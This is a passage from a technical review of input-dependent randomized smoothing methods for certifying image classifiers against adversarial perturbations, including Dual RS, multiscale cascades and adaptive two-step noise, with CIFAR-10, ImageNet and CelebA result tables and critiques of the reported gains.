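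Sun and colleagues set σ_e to at least the largest noise level on the list. With a smaller σ_e, the limit that finite sampling puts on the estimator's certified radius would also limit the radii certified at the highest noise level. The estimator therefore always receives very noisy images.

A wrong noise level makes the radius smaller than it could be, but not invalid. Passing on information about the class was the problem with the offset maps of Hong and colleagues, but the estimator can do so safely. Even if it recognized the class and the second stage only repeated it, the attacker would still have to fool the estimator, and R_σ limits how easily that can happen.

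### Near a switch between levels

Constant noise is sufficient but not necessary for a certificate, and this matters wherever σ(x) switches from one level to another. There, two levels tie in the estimator's vote, so R_σ is zero and the certified radius is too, even if both levels give the same class by a wide margin.

For example, suppose the input is a single number, the class is A everywhere up to 2.1, and the estimator returns 0.5 below zero and 0.25 above it. At x = 0.1 the estimator returns 0.25 with probability Φ(0.1) ≈ 0.54, so R_σ = 0.1. The nearest class boundary is 2 away. With 10,000 samples, a fixed level of 0.25 would certify a radius of 0.79, and a fixed level of 0.5 about twice that. Dual RS certifies 0.1 with exact probabilities and about 0.06 with 10,000 samples. Within about 0.04 of zero, the lower bound on the probability of the more likely noise level usually stays below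 one half, so the input gets no certificate.

A longer list of noise levels creates more switches between levels, and it can spread the votes so that no level gets a majority. If three levels get 45%, 35% and 20% of the votes, the procedure abstains, even when the class is clear.

Sampling the class vote at every noise level would raise the radius in this example to 0.79, and it also works for noise that varies quickly among a few values. The program could report the larger of this radius and the one from the theorem, but it would need more samples and a finer split of α. Sun and colleagues do not include this step.

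### Training the estimator and the classifier

To train the estimator to choose a noise level for each image, Sun and colleagues use a fixed classifier to certify every training image at each level on the list, then label the image with the level that gives the largest certified radius. They drop images that get no certificate at any level.

Ordinary training on these answers would penalize all mistakes equally. Sun and colleagues give the example of two images, one with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three noise levels and the other with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A wrong choice reduces the radius from 1.6 to 0 for the first image, but only from 0.4 to 0.3 for the second. They therefore train on soft labels, which weight each level in proportion to exp(R), where R is the radius at that level. The targets are about 14%, 71% and 14% for the first image, and 32%, 36% and 32% for the second.

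The loss also includes a consistency term, which Jeong and Shin introduced in 2020 for ordinary smoothing. It penalizes the estimator when its outputs differ between noisy copies of the same image, which raises the winning probability and so enlarges R_σ. On CIFAR-10, the loss gives this term more weight for images that can reach a large radius, because R_σ has to match R_c for those images. For balance, it also gives more weight to images whose best noise level is rare.

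To adapt the classifier to the estimator, Sun and colleagues then add noise to each training image at the level the estimator predicts, remove it with the diffusion model, and fine-tune the classifier on the result. Fine-tuning changes which level is best for each image, so they train the estimator again on new labels. On CIFAR-10 they train two estimators with one round of fine-tuning in between. Fine-tuning improved certified accuracy at all radii, and the second estimator helped mostly at medium radii. They skipped the second estimator on ImageNet because of the computation required.

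Labeling the training set takes the most compute. It took 6 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10, and 42.2 hours on each of 128 cards for ImageNet (about 5,400 card-hours). The paper gives two sample sizes for the CIFAR-10 labels, 100 and 10,000. The reported 6 hours fit 100, since 10,000 samples take about 14 seconds per image and level, which is too slow to label the whole training set in that time.

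### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 system uses a diffusion model with 50 million parameters, a vision transformer with 87 million parameters as the classifier, and a ResNet-110 as the estimator. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at each radius, with 10,000 samples per stage and α = 0.001 overall. The fixed-noise rows and the first Dual RS row use the same pretrained classifier without fine-tuning.

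| Method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 73.9 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 19.5 | 11.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 39.9 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Dual RS | 68.9 | 55.5 | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
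| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 54.8 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 21.3 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Dual RS, fine-tuned | 71.1 | 58.9 | 46.6 | 35.4 | 25.8 | 18.4 | 12.2 | 8.2 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

With a single classifier, Dual RS keeps reasonable accuracy at radius zero and still certifies some images beyond radius 2, which no fixed noise level can do. Its accuracy at radius zero is more than 20 points higher than that of σ = 1.0, which certifies equally large radii.

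Compared with a fixed σ = 0.5, Dual RS does much worse than its headline result suggests. With the same pretrained classifier, the fixed level beats Dual RS at every radius up to 1.5. Even without fine-tuning, it also beats the fine-tuned version of Dual RS up to 1.25. Dual RS does better only beyond about 1.5, where it certifies between 3% and 12% of the images.

The paper mainly compares Dual RS with "Multiscale", a cascade from Jeong and Shin's *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) that tries the highest noise level first and moves to a lower one if no class wins clearly. The deployed cascade needs no memory for its certificate to hold, so the certificate is comparable to that of Dual RS. Sun and colleagues ran the cascade on CIFAR-10 with the same noise levels, sample size and α. Dual RS certifies more images at every radius except zero, where the cascade leads by 5 points.

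In their ICLR abstract, Sun and colleagues report relative gains over earlier input-dependent methods of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. Applied to the cascade's figures in the table, these gains imply certified accuracies of 45.3%, 34.2% and 24.7%, which are about 6, 6 and 3 percentage points higher than the cascade's. The newer results in the table are slightly better, with relative gains of about 19%, 24% and 21%. The cascade is the only input-dependent method in the experiments, although the abstract mentions prior approaches in the plural.

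In their own paper, Jeong and Shin report somewhat better results for that baseline: 40.5% at radius 0.5, 25.0% at 1.0, 16.2% at 1.5 and 8.8% at 2.0, using the same noise levels and number of samples but a different classifier. Fine-tuned Dual RS would clearly beat those figures at radius 0.5, barely beat them at 1.0, and trail them at larger radii. Part of the difference in baseline results comes from the classifier, since Jeong and Shin's fixed-noise results are also a little higher than those of Sun and colleagues.

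The two systems also fine-tune different components, the classifier in Dual RS and the diffusion model in the cascade. This probably matters little, since either kind of fine-tuning raised the average certified radius from 0.639 to 0.664 in Jeong and Shin's tests at σ = 0.5.

Sun and colleagues do not compare their method with memory-based methods such as ANCER and the search of Alfarra and colleagues, or with the slowly varying noise of Súkeník and colleagues. ANCER's 77% at radius 0.5 is much higher than anything in the table, but its memory scheme gives a weaker guarantee.

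### More levels make it worse

An ideal estimator would benefit from a longer list of noise levels, because it could match the noise more closely to each image. Sun and colleagues tested six lists with the pretrained classifier, setting σ_e to the largest level in each list. The next table gives certified accuracy in percent. Its first row comes from a different run than the one in the previous table.

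| Levels on the list | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 69.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.25, 1.0 | 68.8 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 17.2 | 9.5 | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| 0.5, 1.0 | 65.6 | 38.4 | 27.0 | 18.9 | 8.8 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.25, 0.5 | 78.4 | 48.4 | 35.6 | 25.9 | 11.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.625 | 70.3 | 42.9 | 32.0 | 23.5 | 11.5 | 7.4 | 0 |
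| 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 66.4 | 35.0 | 23.6 | 15.7 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Adding 0.75 to the standard list of noise levels lowered certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues suggest that, with the extra level, the best level is harder to estimate and the estimate is harder to certify.

Dual RS's results with the noise levels 0.5 and 0.625 give an idea of how much certified accuracy is lost by having to certify the level. The two levels are so close that choosing between them can hardly matter. At radius 0.5, a fixed σ = 0.5 certifies 49.5% of the images, and interpolating between the fixed-noise results suggests about 45% for σ = 0.625. Dual RS certifies 42.9%, less than either figure. Much of this loss must come from images near a point where the chosen level changes, or images on which the estimator's output is inconsistent.

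Even without fine-tuning, the list of 0.25 and 0.5 certifies more images at every radius up to 1.25 than the fine-tuned system with three levels. Leaving out the level of 1.0 lets the estimator work with half as much noise but limits certificates to radii of at most about 1.6.

### What the estimator is sensitive to

Sun and colleagues also measured how much radius each image loses when the estimator doesn't pick the best noise level, and for how many images R_σ is smaller than R_c. With soft labels, the estimator picked the best level less often than with ordinary training, but fewer images lost a large part of their radius, and certified accuracy rose at almost every radius. The consistency term again lowered the share of best choices, and it reduced the number of images for which R_σ was smaller than R_c. It slightly lowered accuracy at small radii and raised it somewhat at larger ones.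 Raising its weight beyond 40, the standard setting for CIFAR-10, changed almost nothing.

Other choices had hardly any effect. Labels from 100 noisy samples per image worked about as well as labels from 10,000, and training on a fifth of the images worked about as well as training on all of them. A ResNet-20 estimator matched the much deeper ResNet-110. The estimator is therefore probably limited by the heavy noise in its input and by the switches themselves.

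### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters, a BEiT transformer with 305 million as the classifier, and a ResNet-50 as the estimator. Their list of noise levels contained only 0.5 and 1.0. Certified accuracy is again in percent.

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
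| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual RS | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual RS, fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |
| Multiscale, other classifier | 69.0 | 42.4 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 14.6 |
| Multiscale, other classifier, fine-tuned | 72.5 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 19.9 | 14.1 |

The pattern matches CIFAR-10. A fixed σ = 0.5 has higher certified accuracy than fine-tuned Dual RS at every radius up to 1.5, though only slightly higher at zero. At radius 2.0, Dual RS certifies 17.0% of the images, while σ = 0.5 certifies none and σ = 1.0 certifies 24.0%. To certify an image at that radius, the estimator must pick σ = 1.0 with a probability of at least Φ(2) ≈ 0.977, which probably explains much of the gap between Dual RS and the fixed σ = 1.0.

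The comparison with the cascade is less reliable on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues report that the cascade's public code crashed, so the current version of their paper copies the ImageNet figures from Jeong and Shin, who used a different classifier. Sun and colleagues describe the resulting advantage as roughly 1.5 times at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but most of it may come from the classifier. With σ fixed at 1.0 for every input, Jeong and Shin's classifier certifies 20.6% at radius 1.0, and Sun and colleagues' classifier certifies 37.4%.

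The abstract still gives smaller ImageNet gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at the same three radii, which imply a baseline of 55.8%, 41.0% and 30.8%, far above the figures in the table. These gains match the version presented at ICLR, where the cascade had the same two levels as Dual RS and apparently the same classifier. There, the cascade was ahead by 1 point at radius zero and certified 25.2% of the images at radius 2.0, against 17.0% for Dual RS. The abstract's figures are therefore the better estimate of what Dual RS adds at medium radii, but they leave out its clear loss at large ones.

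### Running time

Dual RS takes 22.58 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 samples per stage on one RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with 14.07 seconds for standard smoothing. The extra 60% comes from the estimator's own noisy copies, which also have to go through the diffusion model. The cascade averages 20.21 seconds, but it runs one to three rounds depending on the image, and three rounds take 42 seconds. Dual RS takes the same time for every image. It needs no shared record, so several servers can answer in parallel, and a restart does not affect its guarantees.

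As of October 2026, no other group seems to have published a replication or criticism of the results. All the figures come from the developers' own runs, although their code is public.

### The estimator as a router

The certificate still holds if the second stage uses a different network at each noise level, because the program always calls the same network inside the ball where σ(x) is constant. The estimator then routes each image to one of several existing smoothed classifiers, or experts. This helps because training methods that do well at low noise often do badly at high noise, and vice versa. Adding a better expert requires retraining only the estimator.

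Sun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two pairs of experts, each with one expert for σ = 0.25 and one for σ = 1.0. The weaker pair used the same pretrained model at both levels. The stronger pair used a classifier that Carlini and colleagues had fine-tuned for 0.25 and a network for 1.0 from the group's earlier paper on the average certified radius. The stronger pair gave a better certified accuracy curve. The router cannot do better on any image than the expert it chooses, and it still loses radius near a switch, where neighboring images go to different experts.

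The idea of a certified router is older than Dual RS. In 2021, Mueller and colleagues built a system that sends each image to either an accurate network or a robust one. They certified the choice with deterministic methods, which limited the size of the networks. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) used randomized smoothing instead. Its router is a smoothed classifier that chooses for each image between a robust smoothed classifier and an accurate, unprotected one. The paper reports substantial robustness on ImageNet with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Sun and colleagues discuss the 2021 system but do not cite *Robust and Accurate*, which is closer to theirs. Dual RS adds the choice among several noise levels, with an estimator trained to find the largest radius for each image.

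Sun and colleagues point out that the experts need not use smoothing. A smoothed router could choose among networks with deterministic certificates, and the certified radius would again be the smaller of the router's and the expert's. They leave this to future work.

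## Cascades of noise levels and noise split over two steps

Dual RS chooses the noise level with an extra network and an extra set of noisy copies. The cascade of Jeong and Shin needs neither, because it also uses the class votes to choose the level. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) takes one noisy measurement of the image and uses it to decide what a second one should contain. In both the cascade and this two-step method, a perturbed image may take a different path through the procedure than the clean one, and the certificate covers every path.

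### The rule and its radius

The cascade has a fixed list of noise levels, usually 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and a threshold p₀, normally 0.5:

1. Take the vote at the highest level.
2. If some class has a probability above p₀, return that class and stop.
3. Otherwise, move to the next lower level and vote again.
4. If no class passes the threshold at the lowest level, abstain.

Suppose the cascade stops at level σ_k at x and returns class A. It also returns A at x + δ if A still has more than half of the votes at σ_k and no other class has more than half at any higher level. If A has more than half at a higher level, the cascade stops earlier but still returns A. The noise level may therefore change inside the certified ball, which the theorem behind Dual RS does not allow.

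Each level is an ordinary smoothed classifier with constant noise, so the Lipschitz bound limits how fast its probabilities change. With p₀ = 0.5, class A keeps its majority at σ_k for perturbations shorter than σ_kΦ⁻¹(p_A). At a higher level σ_j, another class with probability q stays below one half for perturbations shorter than σ_jΦ⁻¹(1 − q). The certified radius is the smallest of these distances.

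For example, suppose that at σ = 1.0 an image gets 40% of the votes for cat, 35% for dog and the rest for other classes. No class has a majority, so the cascade moves to σ = 0.5, where cat gets 90%. That vote alone would give a radius of 0.64. But a perturbation of size Φ⁻¹(0.65) ≈ 0.39 could be enough to give dog a majority at σ = 1.0, so the certified radius is 0.39. If dog had only 20% of the votes at σ = 1.0, the radius would be 0.64.

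The rule has an effect only when votes scatter over several classes. With two classes and p₀ = 0.5, one class has a majority unless the vote is tied, so the cascade stops at the highest noise level and behaves like standard smoothing.

In practice, the program computes a lower confidence bound for A at the level where it stops and upper bounds for all rivals at the levels before it. Jeong and Shin divide α by the number of levels tried so far. With three levels, if each uses its own value, the error probabilities are α, α/2 and α/3, which add up to 1.83α. Using α/3 at every level would keep the total at α and hardly change the radii.

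### One denoiser for all levels

A network trained on images with one noise strength usually does badly at others, so a cascade would normally need a separate network for each level. Jeong and Shin avoid this with a single diffusion model that removes noise of any strength, followed by one ordinary image classifier.

Sharing the denoiser also makes the levels agree more often. At σ = 0.25, networks trained on noisy images have 87.0% accuracy at radius zero on CIFAR-10, close to the denoising system's 89.5%. In a cascade of three levels, these networks, trained separately for each level, drop to 70.7%, while the denoising system drops to 80.5%. Networks trained with a consistency loss, which certify more images at large radii, drop even further, from 84.9% to 57.6%.

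A cascade can recover from an unclear vote, but not from a confident wrong one, because it stops there. With a fixed σ = 1.0, 43.8% of CIFAR-10 test images get a wrong answer or none, and no class has a probability above one half. Another 7.6% get a wrong answer with a majority. The cascade reduces the first kind of error to 5.0% but raises the second to 14.5%, because each level is another chance to stop at a wrong class.

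Some of the confident errors come from the denoiser. Given an image that is mostly noise, a diffusion model still produces a clean picture, and leftover traces of the background may determine what it shows. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier recognizes ships under much heavier noise than it does most other classes. Jeong and Shin suspect this is because of the ocean around the ships.

They fine-tune the denoiser with two additional losses. One rewards denoised images that the classifier labels correctly. The other applies when two noisy copies of an image give the same wrong class, and pushes one of the predictions away from that class so that errors spread across classes and the cascade continues. Alone, the second loss cut confident errors to 11.4% and raised accuracy at radius zero to 83.9%, but certified accuracy at radius 1.0 fell from 21.7% to 19.8%. With both losses, certified accuracy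 at radius 1.0 rose to 25.0%, but confident errors also rose, to 16.8%, so the paper's default combination does not solve the problem it was designed for.

The cascade also starts at the noise level where the denoiser is least reliable. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), diffusion models misestimate the noise in an image at high noise levels, so the classifier receives images unlike its training images. To correct for this, the paper proposes training the classifier on the worst of these misestimates.

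### What the cascade gains, and where it overshoots

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, as Jeong and Shin report it for the fine-tuned denoiser with 10,000 samples per vote.

| Noise levels | R = 0 | R = 0.5 | R = 1.0 | R = 1.5 | R = 2.0 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0.25 | 90.3 | 61.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.535 |
| Fixed 0.5 | 75.1 | 53.3 | 32.5 | 15.3 | 0 | 0.664 |
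| Fixed 1.0 | 52.6 | 36.7 | 24.9 | 16.1 | 8.8 | 0.577 |
| Cascade of 0.25 and 0.5 | 85.1 | 53.3 | 32.9 | 14.9 | 0 | 0.680 |
| Cascade of all three | 79.6 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 0.645 |

From radius 1.0 upward, the three-level cascade has almost the same certified accuracy as a fixed σ = 1.0. Images that stop at the first level keep their standard certificate, because no earlier vote can affect it. The lower noise levels add 27 points of accuracy at radius zero. On ImageNet, accuracy at radius zero likewise rises from 30.6% with a fixed σ = 1.0 to 72.5% with the fine-tuned cascade.

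At medium radii, the cascade certifies fewer images than some fixed noise levels. At radius 0.5 it certifies 40.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 61.9% for a fixed σ = 0.25. A fixed σ = 0.5 also certifies more images than the cascade at radii 0.5 and 1.0. Sun and colleagues explain that the cascade always picks the largest level that certifies the input, which is often not the level with the largest radius. Suppose an image has a top probability of 0.55 at σ = 1.0 and 0.999 at σ = 0.25. The cascade stops at 1.0 and reports a radius of 0.13, although σ = 0.25 would have given 0.77.

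Raising the threshold seems an obvious fix, but the certificate then has to guarantee that the decision to stop also holds throughout the ball. The radius at the first level becomes

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p₀)),

so with p₀ = 0.9 every image that stops there loses 1.28σ. (The formula in the paper's main theorem leaves out this term and is correct only for p₀ = 0.5. The appendix has the general version.) On CIFAR-10 with the original denoiser, raising p₀ from 0.5 to 0.6 increased accuracy at radius zero from 81.1% to 83.9% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 37.2% to 34.5%. At p₀ = 0.9, it was 20.0%.

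The one-dimensional example, in which f returns B only between 0.9 and 1.1, shows the same drawback. With noise levels 0.1 and 1 and p₀ = 0.5, the cascade returns A everywhere, since A has a majority at every input when σ = 1. Raising the threshold at σ = 1 to 0.93 makes the cascade return B at the input 1, as the naive search did, but the cascade then certifies a radius of only 0.18 at the input 0. This radius is correct, unlike the 1.66 from the naive search.

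In an appendix, Jeong and Shin describe a rule that does not overshoot. It votes at every level, computes the score σΦ⁻¹(p) for each class at each level, and returns the class with the highest score. Each score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the prediction holds within a radius of half the gap between the returned class's best score and the best score of any other class at any level. This is in effect a sound version of the per-image search in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, restricted to a finite list of levels. In the one-dimensional example, it returns A at both inputs and certifies a radius of 1.28 at 0.

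However, every level on the list takes part in the comparison, so low levels limit the radii at high ones. With levels 0.25 and 1.0 and 10,000 samples, a rival's score at the lower level can't fall below about −0.80, which caps the radius at (3.20 + 0.80)/2 = 2.0. The rule also needs all the votes for every image, whereas the cascade can stop early. Jeong and Shin say the rule often certifies more than the cascade when there are enough samples, but they prefer the cascade when samples are scarce.

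### Two measurements for the price of one

Adaptive Randomized Smoothing takes its proof from differential privacy, which studies how much the output of a randomized computation reveals about its input. Here, that means how well an observer could tell from the output whether the input was x or x + δ. For a single copy of the image with noise σ, this is exactly as hard as telling a standard normal variable from one whose mean is shifted by μ = ‖δ‖/σ. Computing something from the noisy copy, such as the class, cannot make this easier. The probability of class A at x + δ is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ), the same bound as in the half-space proof.

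Now suppose the program makes two noisy measurements of the image, with levels σ₁ and σ₂, and uses the result of the first to design the second. Two Gaussian measurements with shifts μ₁ and μ₂ are together as revealing as one with shift √(μ₁² + μ₂²). With μ₁ = ‖δ‖/σ₁ and μ₂ = ‖δ‖/σ₂, the pair is equivalent to a single measurement at the level σ given by

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²,

and the certified radius is σm, as in standard smoothing.

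Lyu and colleagues call it "perhaps surprising" that choosing the second measurement after seeing the first result does not weaken the guarantee. This holds because the observer's evidence adds up. The evidence from each measurement is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, which is normally distributed with standard deviation μ₁ for the first measurement and μ₂ for the second. As long as the second measurement's design keeps the ratio of shift to noise at μ₂, its evidence has the same distribution whatever the first result was. The total is then normal with variance μ₁² + μ₂², as if both measurements had been fixed in advance.

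This also explains why the dimension limit of Súkeník and colleagues does not apply. The design can even change the noise level of the second measurement, because the proof compares x and x + δ given the same first result, and so under the same noise. The noise level depends on the input only through a noisy measurement, and the certificate accounts for what that measurement reveals, whereas the naive method sets the noise level from the exact input and its certificate does not account for what that choice reveals.

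If the total noise level is σ = 0.5, then 1/σ₁² and 1/σ₂² must add up to 1/σ² = 4. An equal split makes each of them 2, so σ₁ = σ₂ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. If the first measurement uses σ₁ = 1.0 instead, then 1/σ₂² = 3 and σ₂ = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. Lyu and colleagues use the equal split in all their experiments.

### A mask against ℓ∞ attacks

Splitting the budget does not help by itself, since averaging the two measurements recovers a single copy with noise σ. It helps under a different threat model, in which an ℓ∞ attacker may change every value of the image by at most r. The ℓ2 norm of such a perturbation can reach r√d, so a larger image needs more noise for the same r, even if most of the image is irrelevant to the class.

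Lyu and colleagues feed the first noisy copy to a small network that outputs a mask w, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each value of the image. The second measurement is the masked image plus noise. After masking, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of at most r‖w‖ instead of r√d, so the noise can be multiplied by ‖w‖/√d without weakening the guarantee. The base classifier f receives a weighted average of the two measurements.

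Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture sits inside a 64 × 64 background and the mask keeps exactly the picture, which is a quarter of all values. The factor is then √(1/4) = ½. With σ = 0.5 and an equal split, the second measurement has noise of 0.35 on the kept values instead of 0.71. Averaging the two measurements lowers the noise to 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. Under standard smoothing with the same ℓ∞ guarantee, the noise on these values would be 0.5.

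Lyu and colleagues also built their first test this way, placing each CIFAR-10 image at a random position along the edge of an unrelated background image and varying the total size. The table gives the percent accuracy at radius zero for σ = 0.5, averaged over three training runs. The fixed mask is the same for all images, so it uses only one measurement.

| Image size | Standard smoothing | Fixed mask | Slowly varying noise | Adaptive mask |
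|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (no background) | 63.6 | 64.8 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| 48 × 48 | 64.3 | 64.1 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| 64 × 64 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 45.1 | 69.9 |
| 96 × 96 | 56.6 | 59.5 | 10.8 | 69.8 |

The largest gain was at σ = 1.0 and 96 × 96, where the adaptive mask reached 56.3% and the best alternative, UniCR, reached 41.3%. UniCR learns the noise distribution during training. Rows are not comparable because the certified ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/√d at a fixed σ. The experiments used only 200 test images and a failure probability of 0.05 instead of the usual 0.001, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

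Lyu and colleagues ran the published code for the method of Súkeník and colleagues unchanged, and it did no better than guessing on the largest images. The method sets the noise level by an image's distance from its nearest training images. This distance is greater for larger images, so the code may have added too much noise.

The second, less artificial test is to decide whether the mouth is slightly open in photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The photographs are randomly cropped to 160 × 160 pixels so that the mouth's position varies. At σ = 0.5, the adaptive mask raised accuracy from 91.0% to 94.3%, and certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004 (about 1/255) from 45.0% to 79.3%. A fixed mask did about as well as standard smoothing, because no single mask suits every photograph.

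On unmodified ImageNet images the gains are much smaller. At σ = 0.5, accuracy changed from 57.2% to 57.4%, and certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.001 rose from 48.9% to 50.5%. At σ = 0.25, accuracy fell slightly. Objects in ImageNet often fill much of the picture, which probably leaves little to mask. The extra network and measurement roughly double the certification time, from 12 to 26 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

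### Why the gain does not carry over to ℓ2 attacks

Sun and colleagues object that the method does not generalize to ℓ2 perturbations. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the mask has this limitation, although the composition theorem holds for ℓ2. An ℓ2 attacker can put the whole perturbation on the pixels the mask keeps, so masking does not reduce the perturbation's norm and the noise has to stay at σ₂.

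The same obstacle applies beyond masks. Suppose the second measurement is any linear function of the image that never lengthens a perturbation, plus noise of level σ₂. The program could produce the same measurement by applying that function to a plain noisy copy of the image and adding more noise. Two such measurements therefore contain no more information than one copy with noise σ. They can still help in practice if they make that information easier for a network to use.

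In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) attempt this for ℓ2 by extending the composition argument to a diffusion model with many steps. Their method starts from pure noise instead of a noisy copy of the input image x, and the diffusion model turns that noise into an image over 20 steps. At each step, the model predicts the finished image, then the program mixes in a fraction of x and adds fresh noise, so each step is one more noisy measurement of x.

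The diffusion model chooses the noise for each step and pixel from the current state, so how much of the budget a step will use is not known in advance. The program therefore uses a privacy filter, which tracks the budget used on each pixel. Once another step would exceed the total of 1/σ², the program stops using x for that pixel. Further denoising without x uses no budget, and the certified radius is again σm.

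The published algorithm sets the initial budget to 1/σ, while the proof requires 1/σ². The two agree only at σ = 1. If the experiments at σ = 2.0 had followed the published algorithm, they would have used twice the allowed budget, and the correct radii would be those for a noise level of 1.41.

The evaluation covers 250 ImageNet images and reports accuracy only at radius zero. The table gives the percentage of images with a correct and certified prediction. DensePure, by Xiao and colleagues, also denoises over several steps but adds all the noise at the start. Both multi-step methods take a majority vote over five denoised versions of each noisy sample.

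| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising (Carlini and colleagues) | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| Guided denoising | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |

Guided denoising beats one-step denoising by 8 points at σ = 1.5 and 5 points at σ = 2.0, but DensePure achieves most of this gain without guidance, trailing guided denoising by three images at σ = 1.5 and two at σ = 2.0. At σ = 1.0, guided denoising does worse than both other methods. Shpilevskiy and colleagues attribute the improvement at high noise to more detailed images, but note the risk that a blurry dog may turn into a detailed cat.
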